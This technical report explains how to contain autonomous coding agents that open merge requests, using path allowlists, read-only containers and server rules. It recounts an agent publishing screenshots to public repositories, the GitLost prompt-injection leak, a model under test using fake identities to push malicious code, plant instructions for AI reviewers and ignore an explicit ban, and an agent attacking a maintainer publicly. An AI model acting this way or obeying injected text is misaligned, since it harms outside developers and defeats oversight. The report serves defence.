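# Coding agents that open merge requests on their own: limiting what they can touch, handling their credentials and tracking what each task costs

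## What is a coding agent that opens merge requests?

A coding agent is a program that connects a large language model to a programmer's tools, so that the model can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and see the output. Some coding agents sit in a developer's editor and work while the developer watches. Others take a written task, work on it alone in an isolated environment, then propose their changes for a person to accept or refuse. Such a proposal is called a "pull request" on GitHub and a "merge request" on GitLab, two services that host software projects. This report uses "merge request" for both.

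Agents now write the first draft of a large share of these proposals. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported from the company's annual figures that the share on GitHub rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40%, or 110 million merge requests, in September. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share is probably higher. It also counts proposals, not lines of code, and the figures don't measure the software's quality, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cautions.

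### Repositories, pipelines and containers

A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Most projects keep that history with a program called git. A developer records a set of changes as a commit, a snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a short message. A branch is a named line of commits. One branch, usually named "main", holds the version the team treats as current. Someone who wants to change that version makes a new branch, commits there, pushes (uploads) the branch to the hosting service and opens a merge request. Colleagues see the patch (the exact file changes) on the merge request's page, and they either merge it into the main branch or close the request. Much of this work starts from an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of bugs and feature requests.

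A pipeline is the set of automatic jobs, such as builds and tests, that a repository starts when code changes. GitHub's pipeline system is GitHub Actions, and GitLab's is GitLab CI/CD. In both, the machine that runs a job is called a runner. A container is an isolated environment on that machine, with its own files and processes, which the runner can create in seconds and delete afterwards. Some containers are more strongly isolated than others.

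A credential, such as a password, key or access token, proves to a service that the caller is allowed to act. An access token is a long string that works for whoever holds it. "Token" alone means the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Model providers bill by the number of these tokens.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a company keeps a program in one repository, with the code under `src/` and the user manual under `docs/`. Developers rename an option and forget to update the manual, so the company sets up an agent to update it after each code change. A run is one execution of this agent on one task, from the start until it opens a merge request or fails.

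A trigger starts the agent. Here the trigger is a merged code change; in other set-ups it is an issue assigned to the agent, a comment that mentions the agent by name, or a schedule. The trigger also determines how much information the agent starts with. According to GitLab's *Triggers*, a mention on GitLab passes the whole comment to the agent, most other events pass little more than a web address and the event's name, and a schedule passes only the project's address. Whoever sets up the trigger can add up to 4,096 characters of standing instructions before this information.

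Ordinary software then creates a fresh container, so that nothing is left over from earlier runs, and copies the repository into it. *Architecture*, the design document for a sample agent platform from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how the work is divided. A conventional program checks that the task is admissible, assembles the prompt, starts the agent's session, waits for it to end, looks for the resulting merge request and cleans up. Only the session involves a language model. This division matters for safety because a limit enforced by the conventional program holds regardless of what text the model produces.

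The agent program runs a loop inside the session. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as "read a file", "search", "edit a file" and "run a command". The model can only return text, which may include a request to use one of the tools. The agent program carries out the request in the container, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which returns its next request. For the renamed option, the model might return requests to read the merged change, search `docs/` for the old name, edit the two pages where it occurs and run a check for broken links. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message instead of a request, or when the run reaches a limit on time or on the number of rounds. The model reads everything the tools return, including text that outsiders wrote. That makes prompt injection possible, in which such text makes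 the agent follow an outsider's instructions.

The changes the agent has made by then form the patch. The patch is committed to a new branch, the branch is pushed to the hosting service, and a merge request is opened. In many products the agent pushes the branch itself. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read the repository and request a change, and a separate job with its own permissions checks the request and carries it out. This arrangement is called a staged write in this report. Some runs produce no merge request. GitLab's agent may conclude that the code needs no change and stop. For the documentation agent, that will often be the right result, because many code changes leave the manual correct.

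Then the pipeline's checks run on the proposed change. With GitHub's Copilot agent, they wait until someone with write access to the repository approves them, because the pipeline would execute code written by an agent. Finally, a person reads the patch and merges it, closes it, or comments asking for changes, which can prompt the agent to revise it.

### The main products in late 2026

GitHub Copilot cloud agent runs in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions. A user starts it by assigning it an issue or a security alert, writing a request in GitHub's agents panel or mentioning it on an existing merge request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is limited to one repository, one branch and at most one merge request, and must end within 59 minutes. Automations, which are available only for private and internal repositories, can also start the agent on a schedule,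 when someone opens an issue or a merge request, or when new commits arrive on a merge request. Since August 2026, a comment with a preset text can also trigger an automation. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) lists writing documentation to match a code change as one use.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview on 11 June 2026, also runs on GitHub Actions, either on GitHub's runners or on a company's own. The user describes the job in a text file, and a tool translates the file into an ordinary pipeline. Repository events, a schedule or a manual start can trigger the pipeline. Users can choose which agent it runs, and GitHub lists Copilot, Claude, Codex and Antigravity as options.

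GitLab's counterpart is the GitLab Duo Agent Platform, whose agents work through "flows" that run as jobs in GitLab CI/CD. GitLab's *Developer Flow* describes the flow for writing code, which turns an issue or a comment into a draft merge request and uses either the project's own runners or ones that GitLab hosts. Each flow belongs to a service account, which is an account for a machine rather than a person. A flow starts when someone mentions or assigns that account, when a pipeline changes state, or on certain events in merge requests and issues. Flows can also run on a schedule, a feature still in beta. Except for scheduled flows, GitLab generally requires a person to perform the triggering action, so one flow cannot start another by mentioning its account. However, a project can deliberately chain flows through changes in an issue's status.

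Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also run in GitLab pipelines through an integration that GitLab maintains, which is still in beta. It runs as an ordinary job on the project's runners. According to Anthropic, a person can start the job manually or a merge request event can trigger it. Mentioning `@claude` in a comment works only if the project also sets up a small program that listens for comments and starts the pipeline.

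Some companies host the agent themselves. AWS's sample platform, for example, runs each task in a small virtual machine inside the customer's cloud account. Tasks come from a command line, another program or a schedule.

### Blast radius and likelihood

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of any of these products into how likely a run is to go wrong and how much damage it could do. The second part is called the blast radius, meaning the most damage a run could do if the agent made a mistake, fell for a deception or misbehaved.

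The damage a coding agent can do depends on what the run can reach, not on how good the model is. If a documentation agent has an administrator's access token, a single confused run could delete branches, rewrite the pipeline or read other projects. If it can only propose changes to the manual, it is just as likely to get confused, but the result is a bad page that a reviewer rejects. A better model would get confused less often, but it wouldn't limit what a confused run could damage.

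Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have made harm less likely, but the potential damage has grown because people give more capable agents more access. Stronger models make fewer plain errors, but Anthropic has also seen its models escape a closed environment because that helped them finish the task. Its automatic filter for overeager actions stops about 83% of them before they execute, so roughly one in six get through. AWS bases its cost estimates on 50 tasks a day. At that volume, if one run in a thousand went badly wrong (an illustrative figure), a bad run would occur about every twenty days. Anyone operating an agent at this scale should plan on bad runs happening.

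A person attending an agent can in principle catch it. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic thinks people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, which seems plausible.

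An unattended run lacks even this weak check. AWS's design has no confirmation prompts. When people write instructions for a flow, GitLab warns them that nobody will be there to answer its questions. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that runs that no person initiates carry additional risks, and the protections GitHub offers are mostly decisions someone makes beforehand, especially which tools the agent may use. Whoever sets up the run therefore has to block in advance any step that a supervisor would have refused.

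The person who reviews a merge request sees the patch, which is only part of what the agent did during the run. If the agent ran a command that sent the company's source code to a stranger's server, the patch would not show it, and closing the merge request would not bring the code back. AWS argues that its agents can have full permissions inside their virtual machines because any mistake stays confined to one branch of one repository. That is right for changes to files, but it is right for leaks only as far as the network and the credentials are also limited. AWS does put network controls around its machines.

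Anthropic says that tight limits set in advance also let people supervise an agent less closely within them. It publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can work there without asking for approval at every step.

### What the documentation agent needs

Some companies already use agents of this kind for documentation. GitHub describes one used by the team behind Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for building applications. When a code change is merged, the agent drafts the matching documentation, opens a draft merge request in the documentation site's separate repository and asks an expert on the feature to review it. Atlassian, which runs the hosting service Bitbucket, starts its documentation agent only when files in certain source folders change. GitHub publishes specifications for documentation workflows, which users can edit to suit their own repositories (*Meet the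 Workflows*, 2026).

The company in the running example keeps code and manual in one repository, which is simpler than Aspire's arrangement but puts the agent closer to files it has no business changing. Its task calls for very little:

| The agent needs to | It does not need to |
|---|---|
| read the project's code and manual | read the company's other projects |
| write files under `docs/` | change code, tests or the pipeline's configuration |
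| reach the language model and the repository's host | reach any other address on the internet |
| open one merge request | push to the main branch, or approve or merge anything |

The agent also does not need the other credentials that a company's pipelines often hold, such as keys for releasing the program to customers or database passwords.

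## What can go wrong when an agent can write to a repository?

The failures of coding agents have three main causes. The agent may make a mistake or improvise while trying to finish its task, an outsider may deceive it with text that it reads, or the model may do harm that nobody asked for, such as lying to a stranger or attacking somebody's computer. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better tools make improvisation rarer, and keeping strangers' text away from the agent makes such deception rarer, but neither does much to stop a model from attacking a third party unprompted. Limiting what the agent can reach reduces the damage in all three cases.

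### Improvisation: the screenshot leak

Developers who fix a program's interface often add a screenshot to the merge request to show the reviewer that the fix works, and they now ask coding agents to do the same. But GitHub's image upload for merge requests works only in a web browser, and coding agents work from the command line. Some agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone could open them.

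Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal screenshots in over 900 public repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The agent ran on the developer's laptop, outside the company's GitHub organisation, so the security team did not notice. The images were still online when Glow Labs got in touch.

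Glow Labs then reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach its screenshots from the private repository, reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere, and created a public repository for them. The request was legitimate, but the agent had no approved way to fulfil it, and its GitHub account allowed it to create public repositories. The incident involved no planted instructions from an outsider and no attempt to cause harm.

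It is less clear how many of the 13,000 images reached the public this way. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow Labs says the agent found this tool by itself at several large organisations, but a developer could equally have chosen it. At one software vendor, publishing screenshots openly became normal practice. Within a week, more than a dozen agents there had saved the method as a reusable skill, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features that were weeks or months from release. All the figures come from Glow Labs, which did not name the organisations. The missing upload facility explains the pattern well enough, but the figures don't show how often agents chose the method themselves and how often they followed a team's habit.

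Glow Labs advises security teams to configure agents not to work unattended. That is reasonable on a developer's laptop, but it doesn't help a company that wants an unattended agent. Blocking most of the internet wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the images went to GitHub, which an agent working on a GitHub repository has to reach. An account that cannot create repositories would have stopped it, as would an approved, private place to put images. The documentation agent could run into the same problem if its instructions asked it to show reviewers how an edited page looks.

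### Deception: GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that needed no password, no programming and no access to the victim's systems. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how he and his colleagues opened an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive who had just met a customer, but it contained instructions for the agent. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent started, fetched a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted its contents as a comment on the public issue.

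Levi's team ran this demonstration on test repositories. The private file was a README, the page that introduces a project, but a real attacker would have asked for something more valuable.

The leak depended on three features of the workflow: it read text that any stranger could write, it had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and it could post public comments. Removing any one of these would have stopped this attack, because the attacker needed the first to supply a false instruction, the second to reach private data and the third to see the result. Any of the three can look harmless to the person who grants it. An agent that answers questions on public issues has to read them and reply to them, and access to the organisation's other repositories would make its answers better.

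Levi got past the guardrails GitHub had put in place against this kind of leak. He also found that the attack worked with triggers other than assigning the issue.

GitLost seems to me partly a flaw in GitHub's product and partly a mistake in one configuration. Levi calls it a critical vulnerability and traces it to the lack of a firm boundary between the operator's instructions and text from outsiders. But the access token that GitHub Actions automatically gives a job covers only that job's own repository, so a workflow can read other private repositories only if somebody has given it wider access. GitHub can strengthen the guardrails, while the company can only narrow the access. Narrowing access is more dependable, because a guardrail that relies on a model to recognise bad requests will sometimes miss one.

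Staged writes alone do not solve this problem. The workflow's operator had allowed the agent to post comments, so a check on the type of action would not have caught the harmful content of the comment it posted.

The documentation agent starts after a code change is merged, rather than when a stranger opens an issue, so a stranger has a harder time reaching it. A stranger could still reach it if the project accepts code from outsiders, because the agent also reads the comments in that code.

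### Misbehaviour: the AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It tests this ability on a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model must find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an exercise in July 2026 compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. But AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers normally use to block dangerous activity.

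In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them were part of one long effort by Mythos 5 rather than separate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious run, the testers' instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, reports that the model first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine would download malicious code placed in a particular repository there. The repository belonged to developers uninvolved in the test.

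Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through an anonymity network, submitted the malicious code as a merge request and emailed the maintainers (the people who decide what enters the project) while posing as a human. An outside developer ran some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 responded by creating another account to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and the run ended when the model used up its token budget. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

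Nobody had given Mythos 5 write access to that project, but public projects accept merge requests from anyone with an account, so it needed only an internet connection and plenty of time. The institute's security team noticed only on 28 July, three days after the first action, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the model. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled classifiers. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that monitoring had failed and that nobody should test without it. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment good science. AISI accepts that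 its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says the faulty instructions do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

#### Did the model know that its target was real?

In the original run, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainers were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack looks more like a misunderstanding. So both organisations replayed the run without real internet access and changed what the model had seen.

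Anthropic restarted the run from different points. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. In replays that started after the attack was under way, Mythos 5 gave up only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

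During long runs, agent programs write a summary when the full history no longer fits into the model's input. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But when asked directly, it needed only about four additions to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

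These results are more compatible than they seem. Anthropic's large drop came from changes made before the attack began, whereas the institute intervened when the model was about to submit the code. A warning may work early and become less effective later. However, the two teams also changed different things, so timing may not explain the difference in their results.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the model gave. It took a file of instructions for Claude Code as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and hypothesise that it comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they had no access to the training data.

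For anyone running an agent, the most useful result is that the explicit ban failed in 3 of 25 samples. The ban prevented most attacks, so written instructions are worth having, but a rule that fails 12% of the time in a bad situation can't be relied on as a limit. The researchers note that such a ban would usually be in the task instructions, not in a summary, and that a model may give it more weight there.

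#### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic's replays suggest so, since its newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity task and a tempting target outside its scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

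| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
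| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Newer models are not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that this OpenAI model attacked more often than its two predecessors. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it treats them as real.

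Anthropic's models did improve, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models noticed the test and behaved accordingly. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that its conduct was being tested, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. A low rate of misbehaviour from a model that recognises the test is weak evidence of how it acts when it doesn't. I would not give an agent wider access based on these figures.

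The reasons in the last column are more encouraging for an operator. Mythos 5 held back mostly because of obstacles, such as having no way to open an email or GitHub account, and an operator can put obstacles like these in place. The same column makes GPT-5.5's zero look less reassuring, since it might have gone further with fewer obstacles.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks, where the instructions ask the agent to attack something. An agent correcting a manual isn't asked to do that, so I expect serious misbehaviour to be much rarer there, though no one has measured it. AISI (2026) argues that the findings matter outside testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. The screenshot leak, a milder case, supports this, because there too an agent was blocked and took a route its user had never considered.

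### Harm before anyone merges

None of the harmful actions in these three cases needed a merge. Opening a merge request has effects of its own, and closing the request doesn't undo them.

**The agent can start a pipeline.** In many projects, the pipeline starts as soon as the merge request opens, before anyone has read the patch. If the agent has written a faulty or malicious test, that test runs on the company's machine, outside the agent's container, with whatever network access and credentials the pipeline has. GitHub's Copilot agent waits for a person's approval before the pipeline runs, but other set-ups may not. Even a patch that only changes files in `docs/` can run new code, because some programs that turn documentation files into web pages execute a settings file from the same folder.

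**It can publish text.** In a public repository, anyone can immediately read a merge request's title, description, commit messages and comments, and the hosting service may email them to everyone who follows the project. Deleting a comment does not recall the emails. Text can also do harm without revealing anything private. Anthropic recounts that when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's merge request, the agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

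Other programs also read what an agent writes. In five of the eight further Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model anticipated that an AI system would review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer, XenoSpectrum reports. A company that has one agent write merge requests and another review them therefore gives the first a way to influence the second. Agents can also affect each other across runs. AISI reports that one agent in its test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

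**The agent can publish a secret.** Suppose the documentation agent runs the company's program to copy real output into the manual, and the output includes an access token. The agent commits the page and pushes the branch to the hosting service, where everyone who can read the repository can now read the token. Deleting the token in a second commit leaves it in the first, because git keeps the history, and rejecting the merge request doesn't remove it either. The company has to cancel the token and issue a new one. Until the old token is cancelled, anyone who copied it can use it.

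**It uses up reviewers' time.** Somebody has to read even a harmless merge request. At 50 tasks a day, reviews of ten minutes each (my assumption) would take more than eight hours, a full working day for one person. If most of the proposals are poor, the company gets very little for that time, and tired reviewers miss more. The maintainers in the AISI case did their job well, but they and an outside volunteer had to examine hostile code, weigh messages from people who did not exist and hold to their refusal, on a project that had never agreed to take part in a test.

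## How can an agent be restricted to documentation?

The documentation agent should change only files under `docs/`. A company can set this limit in the prompt, the agent program's settings, the container's file system, a check of the finished patch, a rule on the hosting service, or the approvals that a merge request needs. These options differ mainly in who can override the limit. The agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, but only an administrator can change a rule on the hosting service.

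### Limits inside the run

The prompt is the weakest place to restrict an agent to documentation. An instruction such as "Change only files under `docs/`" doesn't prevent the agent from editing other files. Text planted by an outsider can override it, and even without such text, a model may break an explicit ban, as Mythos 5 sometimes did. The instruction still belongs in the prompt because most of the stronger checks act at the end of a run, and an agent without it will waste more runs on patches that those checks reject.

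The agent program can also block an action that the model requests. In Claude Code, permission rules can limit the file-editing tool to one folder, but the agent can usually run commands too, and a command can start a script that writes anywhere despite those rules. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the guide to an open-source framework for agents, treats rules that match the text of a command as advisory, since the same command can take many forms. Anthropic likewise describes one of its built-in approval rules as a gate rather than a sandbox, and recommends file system controls for limiting what an agent can write. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts them, but the sandbox does not cover the built-in editing tools. A company therefore needs both the permission rules and the sandbox, set to the same folder.

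The simplest such control is a container in which the whole project is read-only except `docs/`. The operating system then blocks writes to `src/` from any program. Getting around this requires changing the container's configuration or escaping the container. Programs that need to write temporary files can use a folder in memory, which disappears when the container stops.

An agent that can't write to `src/` can still commit changes to it if it can write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps the project's history. For example, it could directly build a commit that contains a new version of `src/login.py`. It is safer to make `.git` read-only as well and have a program outside the container make the commit from the contents of `docs/`.

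### Checking the finished patch on GitHub

A check of the finished patch does not depend on how the agent worked. It compares the list of changed files with a path allowlist, a list of patterns outside which it accepts no change. GitHub Agentic Workflows has such a check built into its staged writes, in the job that opens the merge request. For the documentation agent, the central setting is short:

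```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - docs/**
```

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* defines `allowed-files` as an exclusive list. Every file the patch touches must match at least one pattern on the list, and GitHub refuses any other file, even ordinary source code. In a pattern, `*` matches any characters except a slash, and `**` matches any characters including slashes, so `docs/**` matches every file in the `docs` folder and its subfolders.

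`protected-files` is a second check with its own list, which GitHub supplies and applies by default. The list covers files that can change how software is built or how agents behave:

- files that declare which outside packages a program uses, such as `package.json` and `requirements.txt`, in any folder
- `CODEOWNERS`, which names the people who must approve changes, also in any folder
- instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`
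- common documents at the top of a repository, including `README.md` and `SECURITY.md`
- every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot, including `.github/`, which holds the pipeline files

The two checks run independently, and a patch must pass both. To let the agent edit `README.md`, the company must add it to `allowed-files` and also lift the protection, either for all protected files or for that one alone, using an `exclude` list under `protected-files`.

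The similarly named `excluded-files` removes matching files from the patch before either check, and the rest of the patch goes ahead. This suits files that a build regenerates as a side effect. It doesn't let the agent change any more files, because the removed files never enter the commit. However, an overly broad pattern can drop a page that the agent was meant to update, leaving the merge request incomplete.

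GitHub also limits a patch to 100 files and 1,024 KB by default. A patch with too many files fails with an error message that includes the file count and the setting to raise. Both defaults are high for an agent that normally edits two or three pages. A limit of ten files would stop a run that started rewriting the whole manual.

When a patch touches a protected file, GitHub by default doesn't open a merge request, even if the patch also contains harmless pages. It also cancels the run's other pending outputs, such as comments. A failure report lists the files concerned and includes the configuration for switching the policy to `fallback-to-issue`. Under that policy, GitHub opens an issue with a warning, and a person decides whether to turn the change into a merge request. The documentation agent has no reason to touch protected files, so its operator should keep the stricter default and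 find out why the agent tried to change one.

Both checks stop the agent from changing `.github/`, which contains the workflow's own definition, so only a person who can get a change to that folder merged can remove the limit. But the limit applies only to patches that pass through this job, so an agent that also has a credential with push permission can bypass it.

### Six files and one pattern

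The table shows what happens if the agent proposes each of six files on its own and the only allowed pattern is `docs/**`.

| File | `allowed-files` | `protected-files` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/setup.md` | passes | passes | accepted |
| `README.md` | fails: outside `docs/` | fails: on the default list | refused |
| `docs/requirements.txt` | passes | fails: protected in any folder | refused |
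| `docs/CODEOWNERS` | passes | fails: protected in any folder | refused |
| `docs/conf.py` | passes | passes | accepted |
| `.github/workflows/build.yml` | fails: outside `docs/` | fails: inside `.github/` | refused |

The pipeline file meets a third obstacle. Changing it requires a permission that the access token GitHub Actions gives each job cannot have.

`docs/requirements.txt` looks like documentation, but it often lists the packages needed to build the documentation. The pipeline downloads and installs them, and installing a package can run its author's code. The danger of `docs/CODEOWNERS` depends on the hosting service. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub looks for this file in `.github/`, then at the top of the repository, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. A new file in `docs/` therefore has no effect if the company already keeps one in either of the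 first two places. GitLab's *Code Owners* gives a different order: the top of the repository, then `docs/`, then `.gitlab/`. On GitLab, an agent that may write anywhere in `docs/` could add a `CODEOWNERS` file that, once merged, overrides the one in `.gitlab/`.

Both checks accept changes to `docs/conf.py` because the file is inside `docs/` and on none of GitHub's protected lists. But Sphinx, a widely used documentation builder, keeps its settings in that file and executes it as Python code. By default, merge requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows do not start the pipeline, which gives a reviewer time to notice the code. A company that wants merge requests checked automatically will probably turn the pipeline on, and the builder then executes the agent's code before anyone has read it. If nobody notices the code, it runs again after the merge, perhaps in a job that holds the credentials for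 publishing the website.

Adding `conf.py` to a list of forbidden files would fix this case only. VitePress, another builder, reads executable settings from `docs/.vitepress/`, and GitHub's rule about dot folders covers only those at the top of the repository. It is safer to allow only the type of file the agent is supposed to write:

```yaml
    allowed-files:
      - docs/*.md
      - docs/**/*.md
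```

The first pattern covers pages directly in `docs/`, and the second, `docs/**/*.md`, covers pages in subfolders. Listing both avoids relying on the second to match pages that aren't in a subfolder. With these patterns, GitHub still accepts `docs/setup.md` but now refuses `docs/conf.py`. It would also refuse `docs/requirements.txt` and `docs/CODEOWNERS` even if somebody switched off the protected list.

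The allowlist also stops the agent from adding images. The company can add a pattern for PNG files if the manual needs screenshots, but SVG images need more caution because they can contain scripts. Some documentation builders also let a Markdown page contain raw HTML or copy in other files from the build machine, so whoever writes the allowlist should check which of these features are switched on.

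### Building the same check elsewhere

On GitLab, or with another agent on GitHub, a company can write the check itself. The core is one git command, which lists every file the branch changes since it left the main branch:

```
git diff --raw --no-renames origin/main...HEAD
```

The script then fails if any path does not match the allowlist. It also needs its own list of protected names, such as `AGENTS.md`. A simpler version can miss two kinds of change.

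**Renamed files.** Git infers a rename when it compares two snapshots and finds that a file has disappeared and a similar one has appeared elsewhere. If the agent moves `src/login.py` to `docs/login.md`, a plain list of changed names may contain only the new path, which is allowed, even though the patch deletes part of the program. The `--no-renames` option makes git list the deletion and the addition separately, so the script can refuse the deletion.

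A symbolic link is a small file that contains only the path of another file, and programs that open the link get the other file instead. An agent could add `docs/notes.md` as a link to a file of passwords on the build machine. The name matches even the strict pattern, and a builder that follows the link would publish the passwords as a page of the manual. Writing through a link is less of a problem for the checks described so far, because the operating system applies the read-only rule to the real file, and git lists the change under the real file's path. The `--raw` option shows each file's type, and the script should refuse any file marked `120000`, git's code for a symbolic link. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a ban on symbolic links for files that an agent attaches to an issue, but a company shouldn't assume that the ban covers patches.

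The script must also run somewhere the agent can't change. If the check is an ordinary job in the project's pipeline file, a merge request that edits that file can remove it. According to GitLab's *Pipeline execution policies*, an administrator on Ultimate, GitLab's most expensive tier, can define a job in a separate project and add it to other projects' pipelines, whose own configuration cannot override it. A job in the `.pipeline-policy-pre` stage runs before all others, and GitLab skips the rest if it fails, so the path check can stop the pipeline before a builder executes `docs/conf.py`. By default, GitLab also ignores instructions in commit messages to skip the pipeline.

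The policy applies to every branch, so the script must first check that a change comes from the agent, or it will also reject developers' work. The project must also have "Pipelines must succeed" switched on, because otherwise a failed check may produce only a warning.

On GitHub, the corresponding feature is a required status check, which must pass before anyone can merge. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* warns that anyone with write access to a repository can set the result of any check. An agent with write access could therefore mark its own check as passed. An administrator can prevent this by naming the app that the result must come from. Naming the app helps little if it is GitHub Actions and the merge request can change the file that defines the job.

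### Rules on the server

Both services can also enforce limits themselves when someone pushes a branch or tries to merge it. Their features look similar, but not all of them can filter by path.

| Feature | Filters by path? | Acts when someone | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub push rules | yes, as a blocklist | pushes | an administrator |
| GitLab push rules | only for new files | pushes | whoever manages the project's settings |
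| GitLab server hooks | yes, by any rule a script can express | pushes | an administrator of the server |
| GitHub code owners | yes | merges | an administrator, or an approved change to the file |
| GitHub required reviewers | yes, with exceptions | merges | an administrator |
| GitLab Code Owners | yes | merges | whoever manages the project's settings, or an approved change to the file |
| GitLab approval rules | no, they cover all files | merges | whoever manages the project's settings |

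GitHub's push rules can reject any push that changes certain paths. They work only in private and internal repositories and hold up to 200 entries. Because they list forbidden paths, restricting an agent to `docs/` means listing everything else and adding each new folder. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, they also apply to every push to the repository and to all its forks (copies of the repository). An agent cannot avoid them by pushing to a fork, but a ban on `src/` would also stop developers unless an administrator lets them bypass the rule. Push rules are better suited to a few files that hardly anyone should change, such as the pipeline's configuration.

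GitLab's feature of the same name does not stop an agent from editing existing files. Its "Prohibited filenames" setting takes a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) of up to 511 characters. GitLab's *Push rules* says the setting applies to files that do not yet exist in the repository. *Docs feedback*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, reports the same result from a test. An agent could therefore edit the existing pipeline file, although it could not add a second file with a forbidden name. The setting also cannot directly express "everything except `docs/`", because GitLab's regular expressions lack the feature normally used for this.

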